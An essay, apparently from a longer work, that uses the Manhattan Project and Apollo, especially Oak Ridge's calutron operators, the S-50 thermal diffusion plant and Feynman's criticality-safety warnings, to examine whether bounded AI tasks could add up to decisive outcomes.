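# The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents for building decisive results from limited tasks

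## What the two projects are supposed to show

The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, built the first atomic bombs for the United States. The Apollo program, which ran from 1960 to 1973, landed twelve Americans on the Moon. Both employed hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of whom worked on a small piece of the whole. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were making an atomic bomb. Only officials and leading scientists knew the aim, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on why people joined. When Bill Wilcox, who went to work at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked at his job interview what the work would be, he was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Gosling (2010) records in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short official history, that many workers learned from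 the radio news about Hiroshima what they had been doing.

The Manhattan Project showed that a workforce can produce something most of its members could not have named. This matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals for safe advanced AI would confine each system to bounded tasks, which have a stated goal, limited time and resources, and a point at which they end. The workers would be AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out a task over many steps and use tools. An agent that gets a small job and stops when it is done seems easier to check than one with a free hand. It is less clear whether a long series of unremarkable jobs could add up to a decisive outcome, meaning one large enough to change the strategic situation, as the first atomic bomb did. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the natural precedents for thinking that it could.

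### Limited orders and pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the idea a fairly exact form in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). He describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities across most fields of thought) that carries out short-term goals its users have picked. On Arbital, the website where he published this work, the page *Task-directed AGI* defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Such an AGI differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own account.

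An order has "limited scope" only if some bounded amount of effort completes it and further effort brings no further reward. A system ordered to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* also requires every process inside the system to be limited in this way, since a component that tried to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible" would reintroduce open-ended striving.

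Yudkowsky expected a system limited to specific tasks to have several advantages. It can ask its users when an order is ambiguous, it needs only enough power for the task, and describing a safe way to cure cancer, though hard, may be simpler than describing everything people value. But he thought this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Another drawback he saw was that people would be tempted to misuse such a system for as long as they used it.

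A task-directed AGI is a single, very capable system that follows orders, whereas a workforce of agents that each do a small job is closer to the "open agency" that the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed. Both arrangements leave the long-term planning to people. According to the discussion on Arbital's page, forecasting the far future is "up to the humans", and the short-term goals do good only if the people who chose them were right about how they lead to the long-term result.

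Yudkowsky called a large enough result a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that ensure humanity gets safely through the arrival of superhuman AI, or drastically raise the chance that it does. Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they were already doing. Curing cancer does not qualify, nor does making a billion dollars on the stock market. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Using a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them ten thousand times faster would qualify, even though the researchers might still fail, because it would change the best strategy. The central question for limited AI is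 therefore which pivotal act an AI could perform while remaining much safer to build than an AI that can do everything. Yudkowsky thought this question was hard because most interesting acts turn out to need general intelligence.

The atomic bomb does not fit this definition well. Nobody can say that its effect over a billion years will be good, and the American monopoly lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. The weaker term "decisive outcome" leaves open whether the change is for the better, and the bomb clearly qualifies. The Moon landing qualifies only loosely. President Kennedy had asked for a space program that promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and the United States won mostly prestige. Apollo is a precedent because of how its managers fitted the pieces together.

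AI researchers have drawn on nuclear history before, but seldom for this purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and grouped them by problem: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these groups is about the division of labor inside the bomb project. Hatz defends such comparisons even where the two fields differ considerably, because it is worth knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is more cautious, and compares the history to another traveler's account of a nearby country, which is useful for its warnings but no substitute for a map.

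### What each project had to produce

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus when a neutron hits it. A uranium nucleus that splits also releases neutrons, usually two. If these split other nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction. This requires enough suitable material in one place, called a critical mass. Slow neutrons split the suitable kind of uranium more readily than fast ones, and light elements such as hydrogen and carbon slow neutrons down, so whether a chain reaction occurs depends on what surrounds the material as well as how much of it there is.

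More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. The two are isotopes, forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons and therefore slightly in weight. Because they are chemically identical, ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. Oak Ridge existed mainly to separate them by physical means, in an electromagnetic plant (Y-12), a gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) and later a thermal diffusion plant (S-50).

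Using plutonium avoided that labor. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element from uranium. The reactors and extraction plants stood at Hanford, in Washington State, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. A simple design was enough for uranium-235, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of the metal into another. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that would start the reaction too early in a gun. The plutonium bomb therefore had to work by implosion, in which shaped explosive charges around a ball of plutonium go off at the same moment and crush it inwards.

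Ord divides work of this kind into "insight", where a few highly talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and less skilled labor produce steady progress. The uranium bomb was conceptually simple but took a larger industrial effort than any before it. The plutonium bomb needed less industry and far more insight. Ord puts all the scientific work, theoretical and practical, at 8 percent of the spending. The distinction matters for the precedent because grind is much easier to divide into bounded tasks than insight, and the people who knew least about the Manhattan Project mostly did grind work.

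Apollo's product was easier to describe. It was a means of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back alive. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison written for Congress, describes a spacecraft with three parts. The command module held the crew and the flight controls, the service module supplied propulsion and support, and the lunar module took two astronauts down to the surface. A Saturn rocket lifted all three. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, more than 250 subcontractors worked on the Saturn rockets alone, under prime contractors such as IBM, which supplied the instruments.

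Projects on this scale depend on decomposition, which divides a large job into smaller tasks that people can do separately, and then on integration, which joins the results so that they work together. Problems tend to arise at interfaces, the boundaries where two parts or two teams' work must fit. Systems engineering is the discipline of defining a system's parts, their interfaces and the tests of the whole. One of its tools is configuration control, which requires a board to weigh the effects on the rest of the system before anyone changes a part's approved design.

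### How large they were

Most accounts of the Manhattan Project's workforce give its peak size. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) cites a once-secret personnel report that puts the peak at 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944. The total number of people who worked on the project was far higher, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Monthly turnover in construction at Hanford averaged 20 percent. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The report's graph shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, by Wellerstein's reading, though some people may have been counted more than once. Official totals vary accordingly, reaching "well over 600,000" in the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

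Ord estimates the labor at around 220,000 person-years, or a little over five months for each of half a million people. Some scientists stayed for years, but the average suggests that much of the work came in pieces a newcomer could learn quickly and pass on to the next person.

The usual cost figure, $2.2 billion, covers spending to the end of 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, of which Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent, Hanford 21 percent and Los Alamos only 4 percent. Private companies did most of the building and running. Stone & Webster designed and built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and DuPont took on plutonium production.

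Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Other sources give lower totals, such as Stine's $19.4 billion. Much of the gap seems to come from the $5.2 billion that The Planetary Society counts for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. In its peak year, each project cost about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, though Apollo lasted almost three times as long as the Manhattan Project.

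NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractors had 376,700 people on the program in 1965. Between 80 and 90 percent of NASA's budget went to contractors. The main NASA sites were the Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, which designed the spacecraft; the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the Saturn rockets; and the launch center in Florida.

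Stine asked why these two projects succeeded where federal energy research had disappointed. The answer was partly that each project had turned a threat into one concrete goal, and that the government was the customer for the result. Energy research had several goals, some of them in conflict, and had to satisfy a market. A sequence of AI tasks could resemble either case, but the two projects are precedents only for sequences where somebody can state at the outset what the finished product must do.

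### Secrecy and specialization

Workers on both projects had a limited view of the whole, but for different reasons. The Manhattan Project limited it deliberately, through compartmentalization, which means keeping each worker or site from knowing what the others do in order to protect secrecy. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, applied a need-to-know rule throughout the project, so people learned only what their jobs required. Badge colors showed how much each person was allowed to know. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue, while senior scientists, who knew that the aim was a bomb, wore white, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. There were still more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American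 Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, which cites the project's declassified history.

Apollo's goal was public from 1961, so a machinist making a valve for a Saturn rocket knew what the rocket was for. Specialization still limited the machinist's view to one piece of the project, because the whole was too large for one person to master even with nothing hidden. The Manhattan Project had a great deal of specialization too, in addition to secrecy. A chemist at Hanford with full clearance still could not have designed an implosion bomb.

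Secrecy and specialization call for different remedies. A manager can end secrecy in an afternoon by telling people what they are working on, and can then see whether the work improves. Telling people the goal does little about specialization, for which the project also needs engineers whose whole job is to manage the boundaries between parts. If workers did well under secrecy, that is evidence that a worker need not know the purpose of a task, but success under specialization is evidence only that a worker who knows the purpose need not understand everyone else's part. An AI agent could be in either position, because its developer withholds the larger plan or because the plan is too large for the agent to take in at once.

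Five questions help explain how the pieces came to fit together, which headcounts and budgets cannot do. The first is who defined the tasks. If a few people who understood the whole had already done the hard thinking, they deserve part of the credit for the success of the limited tasks. The second is what each worker knew about the purpose and hazards of the work. The third is where the pieces were joined, and whether anyone there understood both sides of the interface. The fourth is how the whole was tested, since every part can pass its own test and the assembly can still fail. The fifth is who had the power to stop the project and knew enough about it to have a reason to.

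## Calutron operators who were not told what they were making

Few Manhattan Project workers had a narrower view of the project than the women who ran the machines at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. They numbered about 10,000, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, and many had just left high school. Tennessee Eastman, the company that operated the plant, taught them the job without telling them its purpose. They reportedly did it better than the physicists who had developed the machines. If so, this is strong evidence that a worker given a bounded task can do it well without knowing the larger plan, though how strong depends on what the job involved and how reliable the story is.

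### What a calutron did

A calutron separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 by weight. Ernest Lawrence, director of the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it from his particle accelerator, the cyclotron. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at Oak Ridge, describes the process in *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, part of the Y-12 National Security Complex's history series. Heaters turned a uranium salt into vapor inside a D-shaped tank, and electrons from a filament charged the atoms. A magnetic field bent the charged atoms' path into a half-circle. The heavier atoms swung slightly wider, so the two isotopes landed in different collecting pockets.

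The radius of an atom's path in a calutron is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass times the accelerating voltage, divided by the strength of the magnetic field. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than uranium-235, so its path is only about 0.6 percent wider. In the larger calutrons the path had a radius of 48 inches, which put the two isotopes about six tenths of an inch apart when they reached the pockets. A one percent change in the voltage would have moved the whole beam by almost half an inch, so the operators' job was mostly to keep the settings steady.

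Many atoms scattered into the wrong pocket anyway, so the plant worked in two stages. Alpha calutrons enriched natural uranium, and smaller Beta calutrons enriched the product further. Leon Love, who had worked in the production buildings, gave the figures in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leon Love and George Banic's Interview*. There were nine Alpha tracks with 96 calutrons each and eight Beta tracks with 36 each, 1,152 in all. The calutrons in a track shared one huge magnet. A run lasted about 75 hours and usually left 25 to 50 grams of material in the pockets for the chemists to process.

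### A shift at the panel

An operator sat on a stool for eight hours in front of a control panel called a cubicle, with the calutrons in the next room. The panel's meters and knobs were for the power supply, which fed the calutron's filaments and provided up to 50,000 volts to accelerate the beam. The most important reading was the beam current. Bob Ellingson, who trained operators, recalls in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Bob Ellingson remembers* that the staff judged a run by its "inage", or how long the current was high enough to show that the beam was hitting the pocket.

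Ruth Huddleston, who started at Y-12 in 1944, described the job in Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, saying she "was always afraid to move." She had to bring a needle back into balance if it went too high, and sit and watch it if it went too low. When she could not control it, she called a designated helper, and if the helper couldn't either, they shut the machine down and called for more help.

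The parts had code letters instead of names. The electric arc that charged the uranium vapor was the "J", and according to Love an operator starting it would say, "I'm striking my J." She could do this correctly without knowing what an arc was. The work became easier with practice, and Chris Keim, another veteran of the plant, recalled in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* that one operator eventually ran two, three or even four cubicles.

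Other people did much of the difficult work of running a calutron. Love and George Banic, an engineer who worked on the power supplies, told their interviewer that starting one took at least twelve hours. During that time, special start-up crews watched the voltages while heat drove trapped gas out of the equipment. Engineers set the magnet to its operating level and then left it alone. When sparks interrupted the high voltage during start-up, an automatic circuit shut the machine down and restarted it. Repair workers included a soldier whose recollections the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has collected. He and another soldier on his shift kept 36 calutrons running and often had to replace burned-out lamps inside the cubicles.

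### What the operators were told

Gladys Owens, an operator in 1945, remembered a man in authority telling her class at the end of training that he could not say what they would be doing, only how to do it. He added, "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" Huddleston's employer told her that she was working to help end the war and must not talk about the job, even to her family. Once or twice a colleague disappeared, and Huddleston never learned whether the company had fired them.

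Some operators instead heard cover stories, one of which was that the plant made a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers. Rockwell also remembered the catalyst story. Tennessee Eastman taught such stories in formal lessons and marked them as classified so that they would pass for the real secret. Knowledge differed by job within the plant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, knew that he was handling uranium but had to call it "Tuballoy".

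Huddleston found out in August 1945, when her supervisor announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima and that the operators had helped make the bomb. Owens may never have understood her work. When she visited Y-12 in 2004, Ray Smith, the plant's historian, explained how her knobs had controlled the separation of uranium, but she said she still didn't know what she had been doing.

The women knew their work was important but not what it was for. That may have been enough to motivate them to watch a needle for eight hours, but computing staff at Los Alamos did markedly better work once they knew the purpose of their calculations.

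### The contest with Lawrence's scientists

At Berkeley, only physicists with doctorates and engineers with master's degrees had run calutrons. Robert Livingston, who moved from Berkeley to Y-12, called it "more or less an act of faith" that other people could learn to run them. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who supervised Oak Ridge and Hanford, worried that the plant might need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025).

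The story that the operators beat the scientists comes from Nichols. He told it in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*, recorded in January 1965, and in his memoir, *The Road to Trinity* (1987). Lawrence had come to Oak Ridge with about twenty people from his laboratory. They ran each new unit until they understood it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman. Nichols noticed that the units they had handed over were producing more material than the ones they were still running, and he told Lawrence so. Lawrence thought he was crazy. When the figures showed that Nichols was right, Lawrence said his people weren't trying. Nichols answered, "Make them try," and the operators again produced more.

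The contest thus measured how much material each side produced, though Nichols gave no quantities in 1965 and did not say how long it lasted. Later accounts disagree on the details. Smith told Blue Ridge Country that it lasted a week. The plant's column about Ellingson says that each side had the same number of calutrons and that Tennessee Eastman set up the contest after scientists at Berkeley questioned the hiring of young women. The Tennessee Encyclopedia identifies the losers as a team from the Berkeley site. *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (Lantero, 2018), a Department of Energy blog post, repeats the result without citing a source. None of these later accounts gives either side's output.

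The remaining evidence is Nichols's memory, first recorded some two decades after the event. He had a stake in the story, because he was responsible for the plant and the result made the company that ran it look good. His memory of the operators was also not entirely reliable, since he thought their average education was below eighth grade, whereas most other accounts describe high school graduates. Still, Rockwell described the same pattern, though he did not mention a contest. A PhD would try to tune a calutron a little better, its output would fall, and the operator would have to put it right. A contest probably took place, and the operators probably won it, but the margin is unknown.

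The comparison was also uneven. Lawrence's people had the newest units, whose faults nobody had yet found, and Nichols did not say whether the two sides ever swapped machines. If the contest did last a week, each calutron would have completed only about two runs. With so few runs, luck could easily have affected the result, since Love found that a unit took much longer to start on a rainy day.

### Why the operators did better

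Nichols thought the women won because they were "trained like soldiers". When the needle moved, an operator turned the knob as instructed and went back to her knitting, while a scientist turned the knob but then wondered why the needle had moved and started "fiddling". Nichols wrote in his memoir that the scientists could not resist investigating even minor fluctuations of the dials, which took time. Lantero adds that the operators would alert a supervisor when something went wrong.

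Smith blames the adjustments themselves. He thinks the women were practicing statistical process control, which means leaving a process alone while its readings stay within set limits, while the scientists kept adjusting the machine to get the highest reading and so never let it settle. In a simple model, each reading differs from the right value by an independent random error with variance σ², as long as the operator leaves the setting alone. Cancelling every error by moving the setting the same distance the other way carries the old error into the next reading, which doubles the variance to 2σ². Leaving the setting alone fails if the machine drifts, which is why operators had upper and lower limits at which they were supposed to act.

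Rockwell had another explanation. He said the women "just had a feel for it", like a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune a Model T with his fingertips. An operator could acquire that kind of skill over months of shifts at the same panel, and it fits poorly with the picture of women who only followed orders. This evidence makes it hard to choose between obedience and skill, and both may have played a part.

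In each of these explanations, the scientists did worse because of how they adjusted the knobs, and not knowing that they were separating uranium did not help the operators. No group of operators who knew the purpose took part, so the contest cannot show whether telling the women would have raised or lowered their output. A production race was also a poor test of the scientists' work. Lawrence is said to have replied that his men were experimenting with ways to improve the process, and experiments usually reduce production while they are under way. Earlier experiments had found the good settings that the operators followed.

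### What the panel and the training already contained

Someone had to choose a number for the operators to watch. The plant's product was uranium-235, but nobody could measure it until a run of about three days had ended and the chemists had done their work. The beam current was available at once, so an operator could turn a knob and see whether it had worked without knowing any theory. The physicists knew how the current related to the amount of uranium-235 produced, so they could use it as a substitute measure.

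According to Banic, the correct current changed as the uranium going into the calutrons became more enriched. The engineers fitted the meters with shunts, which divert part of a current past a meter and so change its scale, so that the operators could keep aiming for the same reading. The operators did not know the purity of the material, Banic said, and "didn't need to know". He had never worked in the production buildings and knew the equipment better than the shift work, but the shunts were part of the equipment.

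Training also simplified the work. Ellingson spent part of the summer of 1943 at Berkeley learning to run a calutron before teaching new recruits. He replaced the complicated names for the sending units, receivers, magnets and beam current with terms about money, which the women found easier to remember. By Huddleston's account, they learned what they needed to know in a week or so, though some of the country's best physicists had taken much longer to get the machine working. Berkeley Lab, as Lawrence's laboratory is now known, records that the physicists' work included making scrapers to clean the slits of the uranium sources, because a residue the staff called "crud" weakened the beam.

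Debugging continued at Oak Ridge. Gosling writes that between October and mid-December 1943, vacuum tanks in the first Alpha track leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, circuits malfunctioned and operators made mistakes. Love recalled that when the magnet began to short-circuit, the beam strayed, at first so slightly that nobody could be sure what was wrong. An operator could not have fixed this by following her instructions perfectly, because the panel did not control the magnet. The plant needed somebody who would ask why the needle had moved, the habit Nichols blamed for the scientists' defeat.

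The rule for calling a helper connected the two kinds of worker. It let the operators ignore the causes of faults because someone else would investigate them. It also limited the disruption from most faults, since staff could shut down one calutron while the rest of the track kept running. For an AI agent to work this way, a developer would likewise need to supply a reading that tracks the real goal, a range within which the agent should do nothing, and someone competent to take over when the reading leaves that range.

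The magnet was again the exception, because stopping it would have stopped every calutron in the track. Rockwell described how the magnet pulled in a steel plate that pinned a man against a calutron. His workmates begged the boss to switch the magnet off, but the boss refused because it would take days to restore production and he had heard that the war was killing 300 people an hour. The workmates pried the man loose with lumber, and he was not badly hurt. Everyone in the room could see that danger, but enriched uranium in storage could become dangerous without any change in the readings on the operators' panels.

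## A missed process and an unseen hazard at Oak Ridge

A calutron operator could judge her machine by one needle, but no instrument at Oak Ridge showed whether the enrichment plants were working in the best order, or whether the uranium in one storeroom was safe next to the uranium behind the wall. The Manhattan Project got both wrong until the spring of 1944. In one week that April, a young physicist from Los Alamos told Oak Ridge's managers that the way they stored uranium could kill people, and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote to Groves about an enrichment process that the project had rejected the year before.

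### A process too weak to finish the job

The process was liquid thermal diffusion. Philip Abelson, a young physicist, developed it with support from the Navy, which hoped to run submarines on nuclear power. The Department of Energy's *Thermal Diffusion*, which draws on the project's official histories, describes the apparatus as tall pipes, one inside another. Uranium hexafluoride, a uranium-fluorine compound, filled a gap a hundredth of an inch wide between a hot inner pipe and a cooled outer one. The slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 tended to gather near the hot wall, where the rising liquid carried them to the top. The uranium system had no valves or moving parts.

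By the summer of 1942 Abelson could raise the concentration of uranium-235 by up to 21 percent, from the natural 0.71 percent to about 0.86. Repeating the process would reach the nearly 90 percent that the bomb needed, but slowly. If each step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2, reaching 90 percent takes about forty steps in a row, and the last column produces nothing useful until uranium-235 has passed through all the others.

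A review in early 1943 estimated that a thermal diffusion plant making one kilogram a day of 90 percent uranium-235 would need 21,800 columns. It would take 18 months to build and another 600 days to reach full strength, by which time it would have cost about $75 million, and it would produce nothing before 1946. Groves also objected to the enormous amount of steam required. In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), he put the cost of thermal diffusion as an independent process at two billion dollars or more. The two estimates are very far apart, but either was reason enough to prefer the calutrons or gaseous diffusion, the K-25 method, in which uranium gas seeps through porous barriers.

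### Oppenheimer's use for it

By early 1944 Y-12 and K-25 were both in serious trouble. Oppenheimer heard about Abelson's progress and in March asked for the Navy's reports. Like nearly everyone else, he had been thinking of enrichment as a way to turn natural uranium into bomb material, but now he considered how useful a slightly enriched product would be in another plant.

Abelson was building a pilot plant of about a hundred columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Its designers had arranged the columns in seven successive stages to make one gram a day of 6 percent uranium-235. Oppenheimer calculated that the same columns working side by side might make 12 kilograms a day at 1 percent. On April 28 he told Groves that feeding this material to Y-12 could raise its output by 30 or 40 percent, many months before K-25 was due to help.

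That estimate follows from how a calutron works. The machine can send only a limited number of atoms through its magnet each hour, whichever isotope they are, so in the simplest case the uranium-235 it collects is proportional to the share of uranium-235 in its feed. Raising that share from 0.71 to 1 percent, a small step toward the 90 percent target, therefore gives 41 percent more uranium-235, which would otherwise require building a large fraction of another very expensive plant.

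Groves saw the value of the idea at once and sent experts to Philadelphia. They thought Oppenheimer's figures were optimistic but agreed with the idea, and on June 24 Groves approved a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, at an estimated cost of $3.5 million. To save time, the builders made 21 copies of the Philadelphia plant, with a total of 2,142 columns, each 48 feet tall. The steam came from K-25's powerhouse, which was almost ready although K-25 itself was not. Once K-25 needed the power, the Army had to add a separate boiler plant for S-50.

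The first columns started up in September 1944, about 70 days after construction began. Leaks held production to 10.5 pounds in October, but by June 1945 S-50 was making 12,730 pounds a month. Its product went at first to Y-12. From the spring of 1945, the three plants ran in series, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12.

| Plant | Process | Uranium-235 going in | Uranium-235 coming out | Uranium in the feed per kilogram of uranium-235 |
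|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Liquid thermal diffusion | 0.71% | 0.89% | 141 kg |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | 0.89% | about 23% | 112 kg |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic | about 23% | about 89% | 4.3 kg |

The Department of Energy gives S-50's product as 0.852 percent, which would make its contribution a little smaller. The last column of the table, calculated from the percentages, shows why the order mattered. Calutrons separated isotopes well but could handle little material. Starting with natural uranium, they had to process 141 kilograms for every kilogram of uranium-235. After the two diffusion plants had enriched the uranium, they had to process only 4.3 kilograms. S-50 could handle uranium by the ton but was very poor at high enrichment, so it belonged at the start. If each of the three processes had been required to make bomb material from natural uranium on its own, S-50 would have been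 eliminated immediately.

However, the plants were linked in series late. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* describes the three plants as operating in unison to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to Gosling, when S-50 was finished, the Beta calutrons were getting most of their feed from the Alpha calutrons and a small amount from the diffusion plants. The official estimate is that S-50 sped up the supply of weapons-grade uranium by about a week.

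### How far secrecy was to blame

Secrecy is the most obvious possible explanation for the missed process. President Roosevelt had told his officials to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, and the Naval Submarine League describes the Navy's research as isolated from the Army's and in competition with it. In January 1943 Ross Gunn, who led the Navy's nuclear work, asked for information about reactors. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, would not give it to him, and Gunn did not know that scientists in Chicago already had a reactor working. That autumn Groves at first refused the Navy more uranium hexafluoride, even though the Navy's scientists had worked out how to produce it.

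Sharing information was no more straightforward in 1944. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being told to bring a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight one evening. William Parsons met him there and took the news to Los Alamos. Groves and his advisers visited the Navy's laboratory soon afterwards.

Yet the people who could have ordered a thermal diffusion plant had known about the process for nearly two years. Bush and James Conant, who chaired the committee overseeing the atomic research, received reports on Abelson's experiments in the summer of 1942. Groves visited Abelson's laboratory that September, two days before he took charge of the Manhattan Project, and left thinking its staff lacked urgency. He went back in December. In January 1943 three members of Conant's committee inspected the columns, and one of them, Eger Murphree,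 suggested that thermal diffusion might replace the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee decided against it.

A well-informed group had considered and rejected putting the processes in series more than a year before Oppenheimer thought of it. Murphree's version was harder to build because he wanted a product of 10 percent uranium-235, which would have taken about fifteen successive steps, each enriching the uranium by the same factor of 1.2. In 1943 the calutrons and reactors also seemed to be making good progress, and few people thought they needed help. By the spring of 1944 a small early gain was worth having, and there was a design in Philadelphia that a contractor could copy. Abelson's columns had hardly become better at separating isotopes. S-50's product, at 0.852 percent uranium-235, was 20 percent richer than natural uranium, almost exactly the gain he had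 achieved in 1942.

Secrecy probably kept Abelson's results from Oppenheimer, who had the strongest reason to want more uranium, until early 1944. It also helps explain why Groves, according to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, was not up to date on the Navy's work when Oppenheimer's letter arrived. But Groves could have asked at any time, and by his own account he failed to see how useful the available information was. He later wrote that if he had "appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion" he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant, which would have made an appreciable difference in June and July 1945.

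Competition between the services also contributed to two deaths. In September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia plant, where workers were training for S-50, and killed two men. Investigators blamed the use of nickel-lined steel cylinders instead of solid nickel ones, which were unavailable because the Army had taken the nickel.

### Uranium in water

Secrecy did more harm in Oak Ridge's storerooms. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a comic talk about his war years, the physicist Richard Feynman traces the discovery of the danger to an argument about measurements. Oak Ridge's chemists were practicing how to purify uranium while an experimental machine produced the first tiny amounts of enriched material. They could not correctly measure the uranium-235 in it, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to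 see their work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but he went.

While walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked, "Won't it explode?"

By Feynman's account, the Army had considered this danger and dismissed it for a sensible reason. Its officers knew that a bomb would take about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never contain that much at one time. They did not know how greatly water lowers the amount needed for a chain reaction by slowing the neutrons. Feynman put the amount needed in water at less than a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb. An accidental chain reaction of this kind, known as a criticality accident, could kill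 people nearby with its radiation, though it would not destroy a city. The Army first reacted to Segrè's question by complaining that he had upset the staff.

Feynman later gave Oak Ridge's engineers a rule for finding the danger point. The historian Peter Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, reconstructs it from declassified papers. Each fission releases 2.15 new neutrons on average, by the figure Feynman used. Let *U* be the fraction of these that slow down to the energy of the atoms around them, and *F* the fraction of the slowed neutrons that split another nucleus. The chain reaction just sustains itself when

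2.15 × *U* × *F* = 1,

or when *U* times *F* reaches about 0.47. Water can raise *U*, because it slows neutrons before they escape. Cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons, lowers *F*. The weight of the uranium does not by itself determine either number, which is why the Army's 20 kilograms was no guide to safety.

### Boxes on both sides of a wall

After Segrè's report, Oppenheimer told him to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would accumulate. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group began calculating how much uranium could safely be kept together in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy then caught pneumonia, so Feynman took both groups' results to Oak Ridge.

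He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large numbers of boxes in one room but had missed the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. An ordinary wall does not stop neutrons, so the two stacks could behave partly as one. An inspector who checked each room separately could have approved both. AI agents that each kept one storeroom below a fixed limit would make the same mistake if the limit assumed the room next door was empty.

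Feynman spent the night writing up his findings and presented them on April 25, 1944. According to Galison, he told the managers that they could store any quantity of unenriched uranium. For uranium enriched to 5 percent, the limit in water was 30 pounds. For uranium enriched to 50 percent, it was 350 grams, unless the solution also contained cadmium. Feynman had allowed a margin for errors in his theory, so starting a chain reaction would take more than 350 grams. The 350-gram limit was less than 2 percent of the figure the Army had been relying on.

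Several of his warnings were about changes that would add no uranium. A flood could surround dry boxes with water, or a worker could stack boxes too close together. The plant could safely keep any likely amount of 5 percent uranium in solution as long as there were four chlorine atoms for each uranium atom, because chlorine absorbs neutrons. But if water got into hot uranium chloride, a reaction that would look ordinary to a chemist could convert the chloride to an oxide and separate the uranium from the chlorine that had made it safe.

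### The colonel's five minutes

Before the meeting, a lieutenant named Zumwalt told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the engineers safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that nobody could obey the rules without understanding them. He added a warning Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, that Los Alamos would not "accept the responsibility" if Oak Ridge refused its conditions. The colonel asked for five minutes, went to the window to think, and then let Feynman explain everything.

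Feynman does not name the colonel. The only full colonel Galison lists at the meeting is Nichols, who admired the calutron operators for turning a knob without asking why the needle had moved. If it was Nichols, he was being consistent, because an operator had a needle to watch and a helper to call, while an engineer laying out a storeroom had to foresee arrangements that no rule mentioned and would get no warning if he missed one.

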